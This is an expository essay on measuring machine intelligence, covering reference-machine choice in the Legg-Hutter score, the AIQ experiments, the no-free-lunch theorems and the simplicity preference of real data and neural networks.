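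*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* proposes a way for forecasters to make the choice of reference machine less arbitrary. The choice matters only for short sequences, so forecasters can put prior knowledge before the new data. In the extreme case, they would put all scientific knowledge first. The whole sequence would then be long even if the new data were short, and the prediction would depend little on the machine chosen.

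An examiner can't use this remedy so easily. Placing all of science in front of the environments' programs would make environments that resemble our world simpler and so give them more weight. This would replace an accidental bias with a deliberate one, which might be an improvement, but the score would no longer be task-neutral. Legg and Veness apply a related idea to the agents, saying that very powerful ones such as AIXI will score highly on any reference machine if they can practise on sample environments before the test. An agent can learn from practice which environments the examiner favours, but this doesn't help the examiner decide which ones to favour. Legg and Veness accept that the choice of machine still matters for more limited agents, which are the only ones anybody can test.

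*Realism about the external world* (2026) instead counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. For instance, after a long enough run of 1s, Solomonoff's method predicts another 1 whichever machine it uses. This restriction leaves a useful theory of sequence prediction but no ranking of agents, because no agent outranks another on every machine.

### Algorithmic IQ

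Even without a natural reference machine, the score could be useful if the machines people would actually choose gave mostly similar results. Legg and Veness's 2011 paper reports one of the few experiments that bear on this. They turned the score into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), and used a tiny programming language as the reference machine.

The language, BF, has eight instructions. They move a pointer left or right along a tape, raise or lower the number under the pointer, read input, write output, and mark the beginning and end of a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the input tape of the environment's program contains the agent's latest and earlier actions. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and the next becomes the observation.

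Legg and Veness sampled environments by generating random programs, extending each one until it reached its end. This method produces short programs more often, so there is no need to calculate K. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample. This differs slightly from the original score, because an environment that many different programs produce gets more weight than its shortest program alone would give it. A bit at the start of each program determines whether to reverse the rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero. Alexander and Hutter later used the same device.

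Legg and Veness had to make several further choices. They removed pointless code such as "+-" and discarded programs that contained no instruction to read or write. They also discarded the roughly 10 percent of programs that exceeded a limit of 1,000 computing steps per cycle. They replaced the original score's limit on total reward with trials of a fixed length, in which early and late rewards count equally. Of the programs that passed these filters, almost 40 percent had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness looked through some of the environments and found those with fewer than five symbols uninteresting and many of those with about 30 incomprehensible. So in this language, at least, the test includes complex environments as well as simple ones.

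They tested six agents and tried a range of settings for most of them to find the best. With a tape that used five different symbols and trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents came out in this order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action at random |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, and ignores observations |
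| Q(0) | Learns how much reward each action leads to in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Also gives earlier actions credit for a later reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own speed of learning |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

Legg and Veness expected this order. On shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower, but only MC-AIXI changed rank, because its complex model takes longer to learn.

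They then changed the machine in small ways, using tapes with 2, 10 or 20 symbols, giving the agents longer observations, swapping the positions of the observation and the reward, discounting later rewards, and allowing more computing steps. Larger tapes and longer observations slowed learning, and discounting had a similar effect to shorter trials, but the results were otherwise qualitatively the same. Legg and Veness conclude that the results seemed relatively robust to minor modifications. They call this only one data point, but say that BF was the first and only reference machine they had tried, which gave them hope that it was not overly special.

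It is some evidence, since they could have been unlucky with their first machine and apparently were not. But they changed only the settings of a single language, and no change was as large as the difference between Lisp and Prolog that they describe in the same paper. The agents were also fairly easy to rank. For example, Q(λ) includes Q(0) as a special case, so at its best settings it should do at least as well on almost any machine. A harder test would compare agents with different strengths, such as one that predicts well but plans badly and another that does the reverse.

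Legg and Veness suggest a second machine, the simple one used in the C-test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado. It has three registers instead of a tape. The C-test only presents sequences of symbols, so it doesn't measure exploration, but adding instructions for input and output would probably be straightforward. Running the same agents on both machines would test more directly whether two independently designed simple machines give similar results.

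### Later runs of the test

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment. The results for Freq, Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) matched the original ones well, but those for MC-AIXI differed. As in the original experiment, changing the observations made no qualitative difference. Changing the number of available actions had some effect, contrary to the original report. Vadinský judges the test reliable overall, but lists its dependence on the reference machine and its sensitivity to settings among its limits. He also suspects that the test may not be complex enough, since it shows only small differences between agents.

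Later studies added agents that learn with neural networks. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared Q-learning, the method behind the Q agents, with two methods that adjust an agent's policy directly. All three reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but their scores differed widely with little training. The study again used BF with a five-symbol tape, so it adds evidence about agents but not about reference machines. It does suggest that the length of the trials, which the examiner also has to choose, can affect a comparison considerably. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) extended this work to Q-learning with a deep neural network.

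The AIQ experiments suggest that versions of one simple language rank a handful of simple agents sensibly and mostly consistently. They don't establish that a different simple language would produce similar rankings, or that the rankings would stay as consistent for more capable agents.

### Humans and a simple learner on the same test

A separate project tested people and a learning program in the same generated environments. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa Cabrera, Hernandez Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes the project's aim as a formal test of general intelligence that works for a wide range of subjects. In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) asked whether the results would reflect the expected difference in intelligence between people and the program.

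Each environment consisted of a few connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved between the cells in a repeating pattern, and the test generated both the pattern and the connections at random. Subjects received a reward for landing in the same cell as Good and a punishment for landing in the same cell as Evil, so to do well they had to work out where Good would go next. The screen for human subjects used symbols that were as neutral as possible, so that nobody would benefit from knowing a particular language or script. It also hid the running total, because seeing it might discourage some people and motivate others.

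Insa Cabrera first tested Q-learning alone, to check that the environments behaved sensibly. In one environment with eight cells, after 10,000 moves, a random agent averaged about 0 per move and an agent that followed Good averaged about 0.5. Q-learning reached about 0.625, and an agent that could see where Good would move next reached 0.83. Across 300 environments, Q-learning did worse as complexity increased. Since K is incomputable, he estimated complexity with gzip, an ordinary file compression program. Gzip in effect replaces the reference machine, and a different compressor might rank the environments' complexity differently.

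For the comparison with humans, Insa Cabrera used seven environments, one for each size from three cells to nine. Subjects had 20 moves in the smallest and 80 in the largest, or 350 altogether, which would take a person about 20 minutes. Q-learning was tested separately in the same environments. It had some advantages, because he had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, and it received a compact description of where everyone was. But it had very little time to learn. With nine cells there are up to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 arrangements of Good, Evil and the subject, and Q-learning learns about each one separately. In 80 moves it could encounter only about a ninth of them.

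Even so, Legg and Veness report that humans did no better than Q-learning. They suspect that the environments explain this, because algorithms do well on simple random patterns. They also object that the environments come from a small family of cell worlds rather than from a universal machine, so the test differs considerably from the Legg-Hutter score. We therefore can't tell from this result how humans would compare with Q-learning on BF or any other reference machine.

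Hardly anyone would instead accept the result and conclude that people are no more intelligent than a small Q-learning program. People can do many things the program can't, and most readers will trust that knowledge more than the test. But Legg and Veness relied on the same kind of judgement when they took their agents' ranking in the expected order as a sign that BF was a reasonable machine. If examiners keep the machines that confirm their expectations and blame the environments when a test doesn't, the weights depend partly on their prior opinions about which agents are intelligent.

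## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

If no reference machine is the natural one, an examiner might ignore program lengths and count every task equally. Equal weights are impossible for infinitely many environments but possible for a finite list. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, under certain conditions, every algorithm then gets the same average score. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves such a theorem for learning from examples, and *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves one for search. Hibbard later proved one for a measure of intelligence.

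### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, an algorithm sees some inputs with their correct labels, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". It then has to label inputs it hasn't seen. Wolpert's theorem applies when every possible labeling of the inputs is equally likely, the algorithm is scored only on the unseen inputs, and every wrong label counts as one error.

The smallest useful case has three inputs and two labels, 0 and 1, which gives eight possible labelings, from 000 to 111. Suppose the learner sees the labels of the first two inputs and has to predict the third. Whatever it sees, two labelings remain possible, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. The table compares two very different learners.

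| Labels seen | Labelings still possible | "Repeat the last label" is wrong for | "Always 0" is wrong for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 010 | 011 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 | 110 | 111 |

Each learner is wrong for one labeling in every row, so it is wrong for four of the eight. The same is true of all sixteen possible learners (there are two possible predictions for each of the four rows).

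With more labels, guessing gets harder but the argument stays the same. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the key step: after any training data, an unseen input is still equally likely to have each of the $|Y|$ possible labels. Any prediction is therefore right with probability $1/|Y|$, and the expected share of errors on unseen inputs is

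$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}.$$

For handwritten digits this would be nine errors in ten, however many digits the algorithm had studied.

The theorem holds only if learners are scored solely on unseen inputs. If the score covered all three inputs in the example, a learner that remembered the two labels it saw would err on a sixth of the inputs on average, and one that deliberately reversed them would err on five sixths. Wolpert leaves memory out of the score because he wants to measure how well a learner generalises. Most of learning theory also scores learners on inputs they have already seen.

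Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give an example in which all prediction rules have the same distribution of mistakes, as well as the same average. Every morning for three days, you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. To see why, pick any rule and any pattern of right and wrong predictions, such as right, wrong, right. The rule's first prediction and whether it was right determine the first day's oatmeal. That determines the rule's second prediction, and so on, so each of the eight patterns belongs to exactly one history.

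The result also depends on how errors are scored. Wolpert (1995) notes that algorithms tie under losses like the simple count of errors, but that other losses can separate them. Suppose the learner may predict any number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance from the true label. Predicting 0 or 1 then gives an average loss of 1/2, while always predicting one half gives only 1/4. An algorithm can therefore do better by hedging, but not by learning from the training data, because one half is the best prediction whatever those data were.

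Wolpert's favourite illustration compares cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning algorithms, with anti-cross-validation. Both hide part of the labelled data from every candidate, but cross-validation selects the candidate that predicts the hidden labels best, while anti-cross-validation selects the one that predicts them worst. Once the list of candidates is fixed, each procedure is a rule for turning data into predictions, so the theorem applies to both and they tie. In a later essay, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) admits that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, and difficult to produce problems on which it wins. He takes this to mean that scientists share an assumption about the world which nobody has managed to write down.

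### Searching for the best point

A search algorithm looks for a high or low value of an unknown function. A baker looking for the best oven temperature, for instance, tries one, tastes the bread, and uses all the results so far to decide what to try next. Wolpert and Macready assume that the set $X$ of points to try and the set $Y$ of possible values are finite, and that every function from $X$ to $Y$ is equally likely. The algorithm must never try the same point twice. Its performance may depend only on the values it finds and their order, so computing time, for example, does not count.

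For algorithms that use no randomness, a short count shows why they all tie. Choose any list of $m$ values, and ask on how many functions an algorithm would find exactly those values in that order. The algorithm always starts at the same point, so the function must have the first value there. The algorithm's response to that value determines where it looks next, and the function must have the second value at that point. After $m$ steps, $m$ different points have a required value, and each of the others can have any value in $Y$. The number of functions is therefore

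$$|Y|^{\,|X|-m},$$

which doesn't depend on the algorithm. All algorithms find each list of values equally often, so they have the same average performance by any measure based on those values. An algorithm that makes random choices is a random mixture of algorithms that don't, so it ties with them.

An algorithm that always moves uphill therefore finds high points no sooner, on average, than one that always moves downhill. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if $n$ of the $|X|$ points are good enough, every algorithm needs an average of $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ tries to find one. If there are 99 points and only the best one is good enough, the average is 50 tries.

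If algorithms may revisit points, they no longer all perform equally well on average. Suppose there are three points with values of 0 or 1, and an algorithm has two tries to find a 1. If it tries two different points, it succeeds on six of the eight possible functions. If it tries the same point twice, it succeeds on only four. Many practical algorithms do revisit points, as *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) emphasises. Wolpert and Macready handle such algorithms by counting only tries at new points, since an algorithm that recorded its results would not need to try the same point again.

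### Other averages that produce a tie

Search methods can tie even when the average doesn't cover every possible function. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, each equally likely. There are only three functions, 100, 010 and 001, but every order of opening the doors still takes two tries on average. If the prize is never behind the third door, the order matters. Leaving that door until last takes 1.5 tries on average, while starting with it takes 2.5.

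The set with three functions is closed under permutation, meaning that for any function in the set, rearranging its values among the points gives a function that is also in the set. The set with two functions is not, because moving the prize to the third door gives a function outside it. Igel and Toussaint state the general theorem: if the functions in a set are equally likely, all non-repeating search algorithms tie on every measure of performance exactly when the set is closed under permutation. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives the intuition. Even if a searcher knows how many of the remaining points have each value, all arrangements of those values are still equally likely, so the searcher has no reason to try one point before another.

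Few sets of functions are closed under permutation. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 possible non-empty sets are. With four points, it is 31 out of 65,535, or fewer than one in 2,000, and the share keeps falling rapidly as the number of points grows. This count treats all sets of functions as equally likely, the kind of assumption that critics of the theorems object to. Igel and Toussaint also have a better argument that doesn't rely on it. In most practical problems, some points are neighbours, and values can't jump by the largest possible amount between them. For example, ovens at 200 and 201 degrees make similar bread. If you shuffled the results over the temperatures, the best and worst loaves could end up at neighbouring temperatures, so the set of realistic functions is not closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint add that this makes it possible for one algorithm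 to be better than another, but doesn't identify the better one.

The functions don't have to be equally likely either. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives the exact condition, which Igel and Toussaint proved: search algorithms tie whenever functions that contain the same values, in whatever arrangement, have the same probability. The following probabilities satisfy it:

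| Functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0.40 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 0.10 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 0.05 |
| 111 | 0.15 |

All search algorithms tie here, but predictors don't, so a tie in search doesn't always mean that nothing can be learned. If the first two values are both 0, the third is 0 with probability $0.4/(0.4+0.1)$, or 80 percent. The best predictor errs a quarter of the time, and one that always predicts the opposite errs three quarters of the time. A search algorithm can learn from the same data that the remaining values are probably low, but this is equally true of every untried point, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

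### Performance as alignment

Wolpert and Macready also give a geometric interpretation, which explains how algorithms can work well in practice despite the theorems. List all the functions in some order. An algorithm then corresponds to a list of numbers, which give its probability of achieving some result on each function. The world corresponds to another list, which gives the probability of meeting each function. The algorithm's overall probability of achieving the result is the inner product of the two lists:

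$$P(\text{result}\mid a)=\sum_f P(\text{result}\mid f,a)\,P(f).$$

In the three-door example, we can take the result to be whether the algorithm finds the prize on the first try. An algorithm that starts with the first door has the list (1, 0, 0), and one that starts with the second has (0, 1, 0). If the prize is behind the doors with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first algorithm succeeds with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.2. If all the doors are equally likely, both succeed with probability 1/3.

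We can draw each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per function. Equal probabilities give an arrow along the diagonal. The arrows of all the deterministic algorithms have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, so they lie on a cone around it. An algorithm does well if its arrow points in nearly the same direction as the arrow of the actual problems. Moving the problem arrow off the diagonal brings it closer to some algorithms' arrows and further from others. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. According to Wolpert and Macready, years of research on it produced algorithms aligned with the instances that researchers care about, although the probabilities of those instances would be difficult to write down.

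*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) turns this trade-off into a conservation law. It defines an algorithm's bias towards a target as the algorithm's average chance of hitting the target in one try, minus the chance of hitting it by random sampling. If an algorithm picks the three doors with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its biases are about +0.47, −0.23 and −0.23, which add up to zero. The biases add up to zero for any algorithm whose clues don't depend on where the target is. With a thousand doors, such an algorithm can beat chance by ten percentage points on at most nine of them, because its probabilities add up to 1. When clues do depend on the target, as useful data do, an algorithm can be good at finding many different targets.

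The Legg-Hutter score has the same form as this inner product, with the weights $w(\mu)$ in place of the probabilities and the values $V_\mu^\pi$ in place of the chances of success. Choosing a reference machine sets the direction of the weight vector. But Wolpert and Macready's cone result doesn't automatically apply to agents, because an agent can return to a situation and use what it learned there before.

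### Hibbard's tie between agents

In the paper that introduced the chess machine, Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch theorem for agents by excluding such returns. His environments are finite-state machines, each with a fixed number of internal states. For each combination of current state and action, a table gives the next state, the observation and the reward. The agent can't see the state directly. Hibbard considers all machines with between $L$ and $H$ states and gives equal weight to all machines of the same size. He allows the total weight to vary with size, so larger environments can count for more than smaller ones. The agent's value in an environment is a weighted average of its rewards up to a time limit.

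He then keeps only the machines that can never return to an earlier state before the time limit. Under this condition, every agent's score is the plain average of the possible rewards, which is 0.4 if the rewards are 0, 0.2 and 1.

Suppose a machine has two states and two actions, up and down. The agent acts once in each state and receives a reward of 0 or 1 each time. The reward table has four entries, one for each action in each state, so there are sixteen possible tables. Every agent collects two of the four entries. It can use its first reward to choose its second action, but that reward carries no information about the entries for the second state. Each reward therefore averages 1/2 over the sixteen tables, so every agent scores an average of 1/2 per action.

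Hibbard's proof extends this to larger machines by pairing them up:

1. Pick one state and one action, and pair each machine that pays 0 there with the machine that pays 1 there and is otherwise identical. (If there are more than two possible rewards, the pairs become larger groups.)
2. The agent has the same experiences in both machines until it reaches the chosen state. It is therefore equally likely in both to arrive there at any given step and take the chosen action.
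3. For every time the agent collects a 0 from that entry, it therefore collects a 1 from the same entry in the paired machine. Its average reward from the entry is 1/2.
4. This holds for every state and action, so the agent's average reward is 1/2 at each step, and the weights of the different steps can't change the total.

Step 2 depends on the no-repeat condition. If the agent could visit the chosen state twice, its first reward there could influence what it did on the second visit, so its behaviour in the paired machines could differ. Suppose a machine stays in the same state for two steps, so that the reward table has only two entries, one for up and one for down. Consider an agent that starts with up, repeats the action if the reward was 1, and otherwise switches. Over the four possible tables, its average reward is 1/2 in the first step and 3/4 in the second. An agent that always plays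 up averages 1/2 in both steps, and one that starts with up and switches only after a reward of 1 averages 1/2 and then 1/4. An agent's average reward therefore depends on how it responds to experience. Hibbard's condition serves the same purpose as the ban on revisiting points in search and the restriction to unseen inputs in learning.

Hibbard thinks the condition applies to the physical universe. By the second law of thermodynamics, the universe as a whole never returns to exactly the same state, as long as some irreversible process is always occurring. But this supports only one of the theorem's two assumptions. The theorem also weights environments equally, which implies that a state tells you nothing about the rewards in other states, however similar. Hibbard points out that people predict the future by noticing similarities between the present and the past. He therefore concludes that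 a useful measure of intelligence must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

He also asked whether some reference machine could make all agents tie, or nearly tie, on the Legg-Hutter score itself. A universal machine could give equal weight to programs for all the no-repeat machines of one size and hardly any to other programs. But many of those machines behave identically, and the score counts each behaviour only once, so the weights would no longer be equal. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior later produced an exact tie in a different way, for agents with a finite lifetime.

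### From a tie to a claim about general-purpose learners

The theorems prove that all algorithms perform equally well under particular averages. They don't prove that no general-purpose algorithm exists, although Lattimore and Hutter report that people often cite them for this. Under the average in Wolpert's theorem, there is nothing to learn. If every sequence of sky colours were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would not make blue more likely than green tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise argue that the equality of all learners means little in a universe where learning is impossible.

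The theorems also imply a weaker result that doesn't depend on any average. For every learner that is a fixed rule from data to conclusions, there is a situation where it does badly and another learner does well. In the example with three inputs, "repeat the last label" fails on 001, where "always 1" succeeds. A standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David contains a version that also counts errors on inputs the learner has seen. If a learner sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a problem on which its expected error exceeds a quarter and another learner makes no errors.

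This rules out a learner that succeeds wherever any other does, but it doesn't make all learners equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot about computable rules for predicting endless sequences. For every such rule, another does well on all the same sequences and on others besides, so no rule is best.

Wolpert argues that anyone who prefers an algorithm has to show that the actual distribution of problems favours it, and that it isn't enough to say real problems are obviously not uniform. He and Macready proved that algorithms also tie on average over all possible distributions of problems, so knowing only that the distribution is uneven doesn't help. A gambler who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, still has no reason to bet on heads rather than tails. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging equally over distributions is another uniform assumption,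 this time about distributions instead of problems, and needs justification as much as the original did. By 2020 Wolpert was stressing that the theorems use the uniform distribution only as a tool for comparing algorithms and are not an argument for adopting it.

Equal averages can also hide differences that matter. Suppose algorithm A scores 10 on one problem and 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 on ten others, while algorithm B scores 0 on the first problem and 1 to 10 on the rest. Both total 55. A beats B by ten points once, and B beats A by one point ten times. Someone who mainly wants to avoid falling far behind would choose A. Wolpert and Macready note that the theorems allow such one-sided differences. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes a general-purpose classifier that does moderately well on all kinds of problems and a specialised one that does very well on a few, with the same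 average. But in the oatmeal example, a predictor can get such an even record only by hedging, because every rule that gives definite answers has exactly one history in which it is always right and one in which it is always wrong.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorems mostly describe the wrong kind of method for practical machine learning. Many standard methods, such as cross-validation, take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate hypotheses that the user chooses for the problem. One can prove that, given enough data, such a method does nearly as well as the best candidate, without assuming anything about how likely different problems are. If the candidates are all poor, so is the result, but cross-validation is still a better way to choose among them than anti-cross-validation.

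The theorems don't apply directly to the Legg-Hutter score, because its weights are unequal. The computer scientist Matthew Streeter proved that the tie between search algorithms also disappears when functions with shorter descriptions are treated as more probable, although his proof doesn't settle whether they should be. The theorems count against artificial general intelligence only if "general" means success at every possible task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's most basic reply to Wolpert is that nobody has to assign probabilities to problems at all, but an examiner who wants a single average score can't use this reply, because an average requires weights. Since equal weights produce a tie under Hibbard's conditions, the examiner would have to choose unequal ones and justify them to tell agents apart.

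## Whether a preference for simplicity answers the no-free-lunch objection

Bruce Edmonds argued that Wolpert's theorem makes a universal definition of intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply in their 2007 paper that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over environments, whereas their score uses a very uneven one based on Occam's razor.

That is a fair answer if Edmonds meant that the theorem applies to the score as it stands. Defending a task-neutral measure takes more, and the full argument has four premises:

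1. Agents tie on average only if the weights have a certain symmetry.
2. Weights based on program length lack this symmetry.
3. Without the symmetry, some agents do better than others by a worthwhile margin.
4. A preference for short programs is not a preference for anybody's particular tasks.

Uneven weights alone don't rule out a tie between algorithms, because Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie can hold even when the weights are very uneven. Lattimore and Hutter make this point in their paper on supervised learning and add that Solomonoff's weights lack the symmetry a tie requires.

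For agents, whether this symmetry exists depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior also weights environments by program length, yet all agents with a finite lifetime receive the same score under it. The second premise therefore holds only for some machines. Ordinary machines presumably qualify, but that claim needs a definition of "ordinary".

### How much a learner gains

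Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner beats chance if labellings are weighted by Solomonoff's prior. Suppose the inputs form a list, every label is 0 or 1, and the learner sees all the labels except the last few. If every label it sees is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it predicts all 0s or all 1s for the rest, whichever has the lower expected error. The two expected error rates add up to 1, so the lower one is at most one half.

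The gain comes from the labelling that is 1 throughout. A short program can print ones for ever, so this labelling has at least some fixed weight δ, however long the list is. The competing labellings begin with the same run of ones and then contain a 0. A sequence can have its first 0 in only one place, so the weights of all such beginnings add up to at most 1, and the individual weights must shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. If δ were 0.01, the expected error rate would be at most 0.495, plus an amount that vanishes for long lists. This gain is tiny for a learner that has seen nearly every label, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

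They prove a stronger result about a learner that chooses the simplest labelling consistent with its training data, provided that the data are well chosen. In one example, the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the correct label is the first bit. A learner trained on the first eight strings is given only the label 0, so it predicts 0 for every string and gets the other eight wrong. If the training strings are chosen by coin toss, it will probably find the right rule.

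Suppose the training set is a small random sample from a large set of inputs that is itself easy to describe. Leaving out some constants, the learner's error rate on the unseen inputs is then at most about

$$\frac{2K}{\text{number of training examples}},$$

where $K$ is the complexity of the correct labelling. (Lattimore and Hutter use a close variant of Kolmogorov complexity.) With 10,000 examples and a labelling of 1,000 bits, the learner errs on at most about 20 percent of the unseen inputs. If the labelling takes more than 2,500 bits, the bound is no better than guessing. Switching to a machine with a 200-bit translator raises the 20 percent to at most 24, so the choice of machine matters little here.

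The proof relies on the training set being random. Suppose the learner's labelling agrees with the correct one on every training input but disagrees on many others. Knowing where the two agree then narrows down which inputs were in the training set. If both labellings are simple, a program could use them to describe that set more briefly than is possible for a random set. A random choice of 10,000 inputs out of a million takes about 80,000 bits to describe, so two simple labellings can't differ very often outside the training set.

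No program can run this learner exactly, because no program can compute the complexity of every candidate. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that ordinary compression software could provide an approximation.

### Why search gains less

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* proves that universal weights also make some search algorithms better than others on average. Streeter's earlier result held only under highly technical conditions. But under weak assumptions, no computable algorithm does much better than random search. The same is true of incomputable algorithms when performance is measured by the number of tries needed to find the maximum, which is a common measure.

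Functions that resemble a needle in a haystack show why the number of tries stays high. Such a function is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. With $N$ points, a program needs about $\log_2 N$ bits to say where the needle is, plus some fixed number of bits, $c$. Each of the $N$ needle functions therefore has a weight of at least about $2^{-c}/N$, and together they keep a share of at least $2^{-c}$ however large $N$ becomes. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every search method takes $(N+1)/2$ tries on average to find it. The overall average is thus at least about

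$$2^{-c}\,\frac{N+1}{2}.$$

With $c=10$, that is about 488 tries for a million points and 488,000 for a billion. Simplicity can reduce the average by a constant factor, but the average still grows in proportion to the number of points.

Needle functions, which are 0 everywhere except at one point, do much less harm in classification, because a learner that always predicts 0 is wrong only at that point. But an agent has to search as well as predict. If an environment gives a reward only after the agent enters the right 20-bit password, the agent has to search about a million possibilities, and skill at prediction doesn't help if the environment contains no clues to the password.

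*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* also argues that universal weights are more natural than uniform ones. If some unknown program generated the function, we should treat all programs alike by feeding coin tosses into the machine, which gives the usual weights up to a constant factor. This argument still relies on equal treatment, but of programs instead of functions. The reference machine determines which function each program computes, so using this argument still requires choosing a machine.

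### How simple real data are

A defender could instead cite evidence that the problems we meet are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for such evidence in common machine-learning datasets. They couldn't compute a dataset's Kolmogorov complexity, but the combined size of the compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit.

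They used the compression program bzip2 to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, to 8.36 gigabytes. If all files of the original size were equally likely, the probability of finding one that compresses so well would be a decimal that starts with more than a billion zeros. An inefficient file format could also make a file compressible, so they shuffled the data and compressed them again. The shuffled reviews took 836.7 megabytes and the shuffled speech 9.69 gigabytes. The original order therefore makes the compressed reviews less than half the size of the shuffled version, but the compressed speech only about 14 percent smaller.

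Supervised learning also requires a simple relation between inputs and labels. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels. If a network gives the correct label a probability of $p$, storing that label takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. When two labels are equally common and the network gives the correct one a probability of 90 percent, each label takes 0.15 bits instead of 1. The compressed file must also include the network and the code that runs it, and the code alone took about 2.5 kilobytes. On most of the tables of data they tried, and on two standard sets of small images, the total was well below the size of the plain labels. Random labels can't be compressed this way. Goldblum and colleagues prove that, for a large enough set of random labels, almost certainly no network of limited size predicts them appreciably better than chance.

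They also tested whether a network designed for one field could learn in others. They took tables about matters such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small image-recognition network on the result. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have nothing to do with each other, so the network's specialised design should have been a handicap. It performed well all the same. A standard bound explained most of this success: with probability $1-\delta$,

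$$\text{expected error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $K$ is the complexity of the trained network and $n$ the number of examples. For instance, if a network compresses to 8,000 bits and has 100,000 examples, its expected error exceeds its training error by at most 17 percentage points, with 99 percent confidence.

### The simplicity preference of neural networks

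Goldblum and colleagues argue that networks do well on such different data because they share the data's preference for simplicity. To test this on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of language models, they generated number sequences from short formulas, such as $(2+i)\times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produced it, in a small language with addition, multiplication and whole-number division. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, much as in a universal prior. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

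GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text. Goldblum and colleagues therefore ran an older model, GPT-2, with random parameters and no training. They had it generate sequences of ten binary symbols and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block it repeats. Only four of the 1,024 possible sequences repeat a block of one or two symbols. Even so, the untrained model produced simple sequences with exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and training strengthened the preference. GPT-2's sequences of 100 symbols were also simpler on average than random ones, in a comparison of 100,000 samples from each source.

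If real data tend to be simple and networks favour simple solutions, one learner might handle problems that usually call for different learners. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, which does well on small datasets, with a larger one, ViT-B/16, which does better on large datasets. During training they penalised reliance on the larger network, so that the combination used it only when the data justified it. The combination did well on both small and large datasets, without anyone having to choose between the networks by hand.

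They also calculate that a program could choose among 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples, with little risk that the winner was merely lucky. The bound above, with the logarithm of the number of models in place of $K\ln 2$, limits the gap between measured and true error to about 2.4 percentage points with 99 percent confidence. (Goldblum and colleagues give the looser figure of 3.4.)

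Simplicity for a network differs from Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, does only a limited amount of computation for each symbol. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this prevents transformers from carrying out many short algorithms that would generalise well, and that transformers fail on some simple problems with recursive structure. Their experiments are therefore evidence for a preference for patterns that are both short and quick to compute, at least on the datasets and models tested.

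### A neutral weighting or a fitted one

These measurements rule out the uniform distribution as a description of the data people collect. The conclusion doesn't depend on the reference machine, because even a million-bit translator is tiny compared with a saving of hundreds of megabytes.

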